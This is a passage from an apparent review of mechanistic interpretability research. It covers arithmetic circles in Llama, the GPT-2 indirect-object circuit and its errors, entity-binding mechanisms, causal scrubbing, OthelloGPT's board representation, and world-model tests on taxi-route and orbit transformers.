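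Steering was less convincing. Feucht and colleagues moved the activity around the circles to the position of a different sum. The answer changed as predicted, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

How the neurons combine two numbers is clearer here than in GPT-J, but still not fully understood. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons computed one weighted sum from one number and a second from the other, then multiplied the two sums. One such neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1. This neuron multiplies, as the Clock does, but it also resembles an entry in an addition table. In plain addition problems, all 28 neurons mixed both numbers in both weighted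 sums.

Circles do not explain the whole bag of heuristics. Feucht and colleagues chose neurons that wrote to the subspace for the sum, all in a single layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues took the most influential neurons from 16 layers. Some of the rules Nikankin and colleagues reported cannot come from these six circles, because any combination of the six repeats every 100 numbers. A neuron for results divisible by 8 should respond to 8 but not to 108. With only these circles, a neuron for results from 150 to 180 would also have to respond to results from 50 to 80. Such neurons need longer waves, a line or some other source of information.

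The middle layers may hold the sum in circles, and later neurons may use cruder rules to turn it into an answer token. Feucht and colleagues did not study that last stage. A direct test, which none of these studies has tried, would be to take the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled with modulo rules and delete the part of each output that lies outside the circles' planes. If the model stayed accurate, those rules would be pieces of the circular code.

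*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further and treats the shared mechanism as a general and reliable algorithm for addition. But the experiments covered only sums up to 200, and the accuracy lost when the 28 neurons worked alone came mostly from sums of two large numbers. The model can also compute a correct sum internally and still give a wrong answer. When Llama got questions about months wrong, such as "twenty months after October", pasting its internal result into a plain addition problem still gave the right total 63% of the time.

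## Language-model circuits retested on errors and longer inputs

Researchers usually test a circuit on the kind of prompt they used to find it and report an average. Some use only prompts that the model answers correctly, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. Such tests don't show whether the circuit also explains the model's mistakes, or its answers to longer and less regular prompts. Several teams have since studied these questions for the 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in indirect-object identification.

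### How 26 heads pick a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the first explanation of this behaviour. One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts of this type, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model's attention heads follow a three-step rule: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

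The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends to one chosen later part of the model without changing its other effects. They took the replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names. If a patch sharply reduced the margin (the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John"), they added the head to the circuit and then looked for the heads that fed into it.

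| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Look from the second "John" to "went" and so find the same position |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the prompt |
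| Name movers | 3 | Avoid "John", look at "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Look at "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Supply the name if the name movers are missing |

The inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. The position signal had the larger effect.

The last two groups in the table have no role in the three-step rule. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over, although only four of them had closely resembled name movers beforehand. The team suspects that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. The negative heads work against the right answer.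 Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty for its mistakes in training.

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin when everything outside it was set to average values. This test left the MLPs running without explaining what they did, though the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads matched the margin about as well, so a good score did not show that the list of heads was complete.

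To check completeness, the team that introduced the circuit removed the same heads from it and from the full model, then compared their margins. The margins stayed close when the team removed a random selection of heads or a whole group. But the circuit failed the hardest test, a search for the most damaging selections, which found some that made the margins differ by up to 3.09. The full model's normal margin was 3.56.

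### When both names occur twice

The three-step rule gives no answer when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues created such prompts by adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This supports the idea that the model relies on repetition, but the rule cannot explain why the model still got most of the prompts with both names repeated right.

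Wang and colleagues had tested only the full model on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the full model and the circuit, and added prompts in which the right name occurs three times.

| Average margin | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
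| Right name once, wrong name twice | 3.484 | 3.119 | not needed |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" connects to the duplicate-token heads, and the ablation replaces every other connection with an average. The circuit therefore gets no information that "Mary" also occurs twice, so it avoids "John" every time.

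When the team restored ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's margin fell to about 77% of the model's. Prompts with three occurrences needed ten more connections. In both cases the circuit used all 26 original heads and no new ones. In the full model, one inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but two others still attend mostly to the second "John", which helps explain why the model is usually right. The model also does better when the right name comes first, and one previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

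An explanation is incomplete if researchers can add the missing parts and the original parts still do the jobs described. It is wrong if the original parts do different jobs, or if no addition could make its rule fit the network's behaviour. By this standard, the list of heads was incomplete, and the rule "discard any name that occurs twice" was wrong as a general description, even though it gives the right answer on every prompt of the original type.

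### The model's own mistakes

GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on ordinary prompts. In a test pool of 100,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues found 884 on which it gave the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one. Errors this rare hardly affect an average, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts without reproducing any of its mistakes.

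Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. They tested the 26-head circuit and three automatically discovered circuits, replacing the ablated parts with average values.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
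| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The faithfulness scores do not reveal this. Each of the three programs looked for a circuit that matched the model's full set of output probabilities, including on prompts the model got wrong, rather than one that answered correctly. EAP-IG did best on errors, but its circuit had 6,498 connections, compared with 402 for ACDC and fewer than 300 for Edge Pruning.

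For this task, near-ties between answers do not explain why the circuits agree with the model less often on its errors. Models often make mistakes when two answers are almost tied, and then any small difference between circuit and model can reverse the choice. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the errors with correct answers on which the model's preference had been about equally strong. The 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. They repeated the comparison for all four circuits and three kinds of ablation, and agreement was at least 21.6 percentage points lower on the errors in all twelve cases.

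Another task was answering multiple-choice science questions. On the harder set, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the full model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers chosen by margins as narrow as those of the errors, agreement was 46.7%, lower than on the errors themselves. But for Gemma 2 2B on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after the same control in circuits with 5 to 20% of the connections.

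In a third task, a small transformer had to supply the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. It was wrong on about 35% of the prompts. With the ablated parts set to average values, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often (69.4%) than correct answers (65.6%). A circuit that researchers had found by hand reproduced errors 41.3 points less often than correct answers. This gap shrank to 8.2 points when the ablated parts took values from other prompts, but that was hardly an improvement, because it happened mainly through a fall in agreement on correct answers, from 77.1% to 47.2%.

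### Putting the missing heads back

Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the 26-head circuit to find out what it lacked, and kept 63. Each addition was a head at a particular position in the prompt. On 26,000 held-out prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the additions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers than the original.

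The 63 additions carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong, and do not help simply because adding heads makes the circuit more like the whole model. Random additions of the same structure also helped, but they reproduced only 17.3 to 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's logits towards the repeated name, until it lost as many correct answers as the larger circuit had, reproduced 20.4%. However, the 63 additions may reduce agreement on correct answers by more than the first test showed. On a further 5,200 prompts, that agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the team had set for its search.

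Simpler remedies lose many more correct answers. When the team gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the model's usual error rate, the resulting circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts, but over 7,000 fewer correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues then traced how the added heads produce the 137 recovered errors. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives a bone to someone, and the model answers "Courtney". The added heads bring in information about the object, which changes the signal that the inhibition heads send to the name movers. When they pasted only this changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts.

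They also replaced the information about the object with information from a version of the same prompt about a "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object often affects the answer through the inhibition heads, but it must also affect it in other ways. Nobody has established what about a bone, or any other object, misleads the model.

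A smaller effect starts at the correct name, "Sara". Five first-layer heads alter how the model represents it, so that the name movers retrieve it less strongly and the negative name movers more strongly. Pasting in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Both effects work through heads already in the circuit, which still do roughly what Wang and colleagues described. The mistakes therefore show that the explanation was incomplete, but give no reason to think its main steps were wrong. About a quarter of the errors remain unexplained even with the 63 additions.

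### Which drink belongs to whom

GPT-2 small's answer depends more on the position of a repeated name than on the name itself. Researchers reached a similar view of entity binding, which means keeping track of which things in a text belong together. A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has to link Ann to pie before it can answer "Who loves pie?"

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), by Feng and Steinhardt, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag and answers by matching tags. According to *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), later work found that a tag for the pair's order controls the binding. This led to the positional account, in which the model works out that "pie" is in the second pair, then retrieves the person from that pair.

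Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that models also use two other mechanisms.

- The lexical mechanism searches for the item bound to the word in the question. To answer "What does Ann love?", the model looks for the item that carries a copy of "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that starts at the answer and leads back to it. The model copies a pointer to "Ann" onto "pie" as it reads the text. A question about pie picks up the pointer and follows it to "Ann".

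The reflexive mechanism is indirect because attention can only use earlier words. When the model processes "Ann", it has not yet reached "pie", so "Ann" cannot carry a copy of "pie" for a lexical search to find. A pointer, however, can pass forward from "Ann" to "pie".

In an ordinary run all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which pasting activity from one into the other would make each mechanism give a different answer. Suppose the model reads these two prompts:

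| | Pairs in order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Other prompt | Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

The researchers take the activity at the last token of the other prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and paste it into the original run. If that activity holds the position "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it holds the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale", Ann's drink in the original prompt. If it holds a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

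The answer "pie" could also mean that the patch had carried over the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the other prompt so that Ann loved cod, which does not occur in the original. Patching in the activity at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching it in one layer later, after retrieval had begun, did. The earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which failed because it had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

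### Longer lists

Earlier studies had found good evidence for the positional account in lists of two or three groups, but position had predicted the models' behaviour poorly in lists of seven. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

Position almost entirely determined the answer when the pasted activity pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the expected one, as if the model represented position only roughly. The middle positions became less reliable as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. Linear probes similarly identified the first and last groups easily from the model's activity but often confused those in between.

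Where position was unreliable, the other two mechanisms had more influence. Most of the tasks had three items per group, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first item in a group, and the lexical mechanism when it was the last. Both contributed when the answer was the middle item. We would expect this pattern if attention cannot use later tokens.

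The team also put filler sentences between the groups. The pattern changed little at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the information about position became even less precise. Almost none of it was usable for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models often fail to use material in the middle of long texts.

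### How well the combined account predicts answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned their account into a formula for the score of each group i:

score of i = w × N(i; p, σ²) + (lexical weight if i = l) + (reflexive weight if i = r)

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by the pasted position, word and pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p, so neighbouring groups also receive some support. Its width σ is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each support only one group.

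They fitted the formula to the results of swaps in Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups, and tested it on combinations of p, l and r that they had held back. They measured how similar the predicted probabilities of the 20 possible answers were to the actual ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version of the formula | Question about the first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
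| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bell curve for position, nothing else | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position, nothing else | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the full formula, which scores about 0.95, and exact position, which scores 0.44. Much of that difference comes from allowing the position to be vague, since the bell curve alone averages about 0.76. The positional account was therefore incorrect in describing the position as exact in long lists. It was also incomplete, because adding the other mechanisms improves the fit further.

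The score of 0.95 measures how well the formula fits probabilities averaged over 150 swaps for each combination, not the share of the model's answers it predicts. Individual prompts could therefore differ from the prediction, as they did in the name circuit. The swaps also force the three mechanisms to disagree. When the team made the position agree with whichever of the other two mattered most for the question, the model consistently chose the group they both indicated, so the positional account could still predict most answers in ordinary use.

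Newer studies suggest that the three mechanisms may not be a complete list. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Gemma models on tracking objects removed from boxes. Removing an object from one box also changed the model's scores for other boxes, depending on their position. This positional effect mostly disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples, so the mixture of mechanisms may depend on the prompt. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports separate, nearly independent codes for the traits of the current entity and the previous one. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* proposes a grid with a cell for each combination of entity and relation, which would cover texts that give several facts about each person.

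### Earlier warnings from induction heads and brackets

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did most of their work, had already found in 2022 that neat explanations left out a good deal. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test than the usual ablation. Researchers list everything that should not matter if their explanation is right, replace all of it at once with activity from other inputs, and see how well the network still performs. The score is

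share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

where L is the loss. L_random is the loss when the part under study receives unrelated input, and L_scrubbed is the loss when it receives only the information that the explanation allows.

One test concerned induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", an induction head predicts "ley". In the standard explanation, a previous-token head first marks "ley" with the token before it, "urs". When "urs" occurs again, the induction head attends to the token with that mark and copies it.

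*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard explanation of these heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. The standard explanation recovered 35% of the difference, giving a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then extended the explanation to include what it had left out.

| Explanation tested | Share recovered |
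|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 35% |
| Also include the other first-layer heads, with attention fixed at its average pattern | 62% |
| Also let the match depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also run four first-layer heads in full | 91% |
| Replace three of those four with a simpler rule | 86% |

The last version scores lower than the one before it but is more specific. Three of the four heads attend to copies of the current token wherever they occur. Because all the copies have the same embedding, the researchers could treat these heads as if they attended only to the current token, and little changed.

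The explanation of the copying step held up well, with 90% recovered when the researchers tested that step alone. Most of the problems were in the matching step. The induction heads compare more than one token, so a repeated "D, urs" makes a stronger match than a repeated "urs" alone. The standard explanation was incomplete about the heads involved and wrong that a match depends on a single token.

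Redwood Research also tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The first explanation was that two heads check whether there are as many opening as closing brackets, while a third checks that no opening bracket is left unclosed along the way. This explanation recovered 88% of the performance. The two counting heads turned out to also check that the string starts with an opening bracket, and adding this to the explanation raised the share to 93%. A more detailed account of where the heads get their information recovered only 72%.

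Even the 72% figure overstates how well the scrubbed network did. Its loss was 1.22, compared with 4.30 for randomly shuffled answers and almost zero for the intact network. But 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed network did worse because it often gave a high probability to the wrong answer.

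One of the researchers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what such percentages meant. A score like 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the lower scores could mean that it was anything from good enough to nearly useless. According to the same researcher, these results led Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

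The percentages also can't distinguish a wrong explanation from an incomplete one. The induction account described the copying step well but scored 35% overall. The bracket account was wrong about what two of its three heads check, and it scored 88% because the check it described and the real one give the same result on most strings.

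## Othello and route-finding networks: a world model or many local rules

Board games are useful for checking an explanation of a network because the rules define exactly what a player must track. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out the board from a list of moves therefore requires following all the flips.

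Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. The network, OthelloGPT, received only the names of squares, such as C4, and learned to predict the next one. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

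### A board inside the network

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The first explanation was therefore that the network tracks the board in an essentially non-linear code.

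The team tested whether the network uses this board by changing its activity until the probe gave a different answer for one square. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as the altered board had legal moves, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in its training data.

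In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found a simpler representation in the same network. They labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% when discs were labelled black or white.

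Suppose the activity along some direction is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. To detect black discs, a probe has to reverse its reading every turn, which no fixed weighted sum can do. A probe with a hidden layer can detect them because it can combine the disc with the turn. The non-linearity came from the researchers' choice to label discs black or white, whereas in the small recurrent networks that repeat lists, the stored code itself made linear methods fail.

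The new labels also made edits simpler. Adding a single vector at each layer to change a disc from "theirs" to "mine" left 0.10 errors, about as many as the earlier, more elaborate method.

Knowing who played where is enough to predict some of the board without working out any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used such predictions as a baseline for the probes, so only accuracy above it counts as evidence that the network tracks flips. By this standard, the case for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "theirs" labels.

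So a better choice of variables made the account tidier, the reverse of what happened in most other cases. But Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the right set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Late in a game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits to the board still changed late moves as expected, which suggests that the network uses more than one method to find legal moves.

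### Working out one square

These experiments did not explain how the network computes the board state from the moves. A person would update the board after each move, applying the same flipping rule everywhere. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer can't do this for a whole game, because up to 60 updates in sequence would need about 60 layers.

A 2024 research project tried to trace what OthelloGPT does instead. One of its case studies, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows the square C4 early in one game. The latest move is A4, at the edge of the board. Letters stand for rows, so B4, C4 and D4 lie below A4 in the same column. After the network's first layer, a probe gives about equal odds that C4 is "mine" or "theirs". After the second, it gives higher odds to "theirs", which is correct because the player who just moved is now the opponent.

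Neuron 421 in the second layer made the largest single contribution to this change. Playing A4 activates it, and its output vector pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" at once. But a disc on A4 may instead flip discs along its row or a diagonal, so the researchers checked what the neuron did in 50 games.

| When A4 is played | Games | Neuron 421 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both become theirs | 37 | Active | Correct |
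| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | Inactive | No false update |
| B4 or C4 is mine | 7 | Active | Wrong at first |

In the second case, the neuron stays inactive because a first-layer neuron suppresses it unless B4 has already been played. Three attention heads supply the information for this check. Nobody traced the corresponding check for C4. In the third case, later layers correct the error. In one game, C4 came out as "theirs" after the second layer, uncertain after the third and "mine" after the fourth.

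The neuron's rule is roughly "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". It doesn't depend on whose discs were there or whether the line ends in a disc of the right colour, both of which matter in the real game. It also applies only to this column. Through this neuron, the new disc on A4 accounts for only 20 to 25% of the change at C4. Two other neurons that affect squares in the same column account for much of the rest.

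### Neurons that match legal moves

The project's researchers also found local rules in how the network selects moves. A square is a legal move if a line of the opponent's discs separates it from one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns across all positions, directions and lengths, or 15 to 18 for each playable square.

The researchers counted a neuron as on when its activity passed a threshold, and compared its on/off state with the patterns on 60,000 boards. They found 610 neurons that detected a group of patterns for one square with an F1 score above 0.99, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of all the patterns. Lowering the cutoff to 0.9 and dropping the single-square restriction raised this to 90.6%.

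Ablating these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Ablating them in the last layer raised the matching move's probability by 15%, so those neurons make legal moves less likely. This may be because training on random games rewards the network for giving every legal move the same probability.

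An overlapping team, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. They then ablated the neurons for one pattern and compared boards where that pattern made a move legal with boards where a different pattern did.

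Singh and colleagues report an effect five to ten times stronger on the matching pattern, a ratio that holds for drastic drops in a move's probability. Outside the centre of the board, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of matching cases and 0.76% of the others. But the average fall was only twice as large in matching cases, 0.062 compared with 0.031. In about two thirds of matching cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the team infers that other mechanisms also contribute.

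The case for local rules is weaker for disc flips. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, matched neurons to flipping rules, kept the neurons whose rules applied to a given move, and ablated the rest. This method predicted the network's flips no better than ablating every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept. Maar calls the result only mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics explanation, because the test covered one set of rules and a programming error was possible.

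Maar also found a more uniform process in the attention heads, which copy each disc's colour from earlier moves. They give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this process matched the attention layers' effect on the board 81.8% of the time. The network may therefore combine general copying with many local corrections.

### Holding a board and computing it

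Being able to read the board from a network's activations doesn't show that the network computed it with a general rule. Probes detect the board, and edits show that later layers use it, but neither test examines how the network computed it. A network that looked up the board in a giant table of every possible move sequence and then chose a legal move would pass both tests without containing any rule for flipping discs.

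OthelloGPT clearly represents the board. When Singh and colleagues removed the directions that a probe used and trained a new linear probe on what was left, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance. The 2024 project's best guess was that the network computes the board with a bag of independent heuristics, similar to the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described for arithmetic, though it could not exclude a compact algorithm running alongside them. The stored board can therefore be a world model even if the network computes it with a bag of heuristics.

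Newer work gives some support to both descriptions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that the probes for different squares share structure, so the stored board is more orderly than 64 unrelated codes. However, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This could happen because the model uses approximate rules whose errors accumulate, or because long games are harder to track by any method.

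### Streets that don't exist

Looking inside a network is laborious, so some researchers test for a world model through behaviour alone. A high rate of legal moves is not enough to show that a network has one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that always gives every column the same probability is right in more than 99% of positions, yet it contains no information about the board.

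Their alternative rests on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations must be legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after one but not the other. A compression test checks the first property and a distinction test the second. Both tests count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each step a probability above 1%.

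Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the next turns they predicted were legal, and linear probes could identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

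The team also tested OthelloGPT and a second network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. In the table's last column, random legal steps replaced 10% of the network's choices.

| Network | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes or games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
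| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

When just 1% of turns were detours, the shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were detours. But the map Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Adding random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional errors don't explain the map's flaws.

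The tests are strict, since one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. Some low distinction scores may also reflect the training data, because a network trained only on shortest routes is unlikely to give a legal but wasteful turn a 1% chance. This doesn't explain the compression failures, since the same intersection and destination should lead to the same options.

A network that fails the compression test can't be following an accurate map exactly. It may have a distorted map, fragments of memorised routes, or a good map that it uses badly. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) raises the last possibility in reply to the taxi study, arguing that a map reconstructed from outputs cannot separate errors in the map from errors in navigation. Training can also change the outcome. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*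 (2026) reports that networks trained on the same shortest-route data handle detours better when they learn to predict several steps at once.

Passing a test also doesn't show whether a network has a world model or many local rules. OthelloGPT scored almost perfectly, although its neurons look like a collection of such rules. If enough of these rules correct one another, together they can behave almost exactly like a general algorithm.

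### Orbits without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a trained network carries over to new tasks. They trained it further on small sets of examples whose answers depended only on the true state, and checked whether its answers to other inputs depended on that state too.

For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, so two move lists that lead to the same board should receive the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this, no better than an untrained one at 0.708, and it was worse at separating different boards (0.624 compared with 0.843). The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as the same. These results don't necessarily contradict OthelloGPT's success in the earlier study, because learning a new task is different from continuing a game. The networks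 were also different, and the ones tested here chose a legal move only about 90% of the time.

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variance in new orbits. They then trained it to output the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between planet and sun. A program that searches for formulas, fitted to the transformer's outputs, found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the outputs of a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

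Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks. The odd formulas are better evidence that the network lacks Newton's law than that it applies five other laws, because a formula search on disorderly predictions can return a different poor fit each time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how the network received positions. The original design divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which tokens represented neighbouring positions. The best linear fit from its embeddings to the true coordinates explained only 86% of the variance. Later layers might represent positions more accurately, but unless they do, the network cannot calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

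Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs, so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how far back they could look. With only the most recent positions available, a transformer came to represent Newtonian forces. Newton's law needs just two positions to predict a third:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − GM(Δt)² × current / r³

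Here Δt is the time step, GM sets the strength of the sun's gravity, and the positions are vectors measured from the sun. When the transformer had a long history, it instead fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Both methods predict orbits well, and neither is a bag of heuristics. A network that fitted ellipses could also fail a test for Newtonian forces, so failing that test doesn't show that a network's method is messy.

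## Whether any test can show which account is the network's own

The researchers in these cases chose between explanations by testing them, which works only if the tests reject wrong explanations. Two formal results show that wrong ones can easily pass. One team listed the possible explanations of some tiny networks and found that thousands passed the standard tests. Another proved that almost any algorithm fits a network if researchers may translate the network's activity into the algorithm's terms however they like. The tests can still rule explanations out, but passing one is weak evidence for an explanation until somebody has tried rival explanations and restricted how the activity may be translated.

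### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's usual standards. They trained networks with two hidden layers on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When each hidden layer has three neurons, a computer can check every possible circuit.

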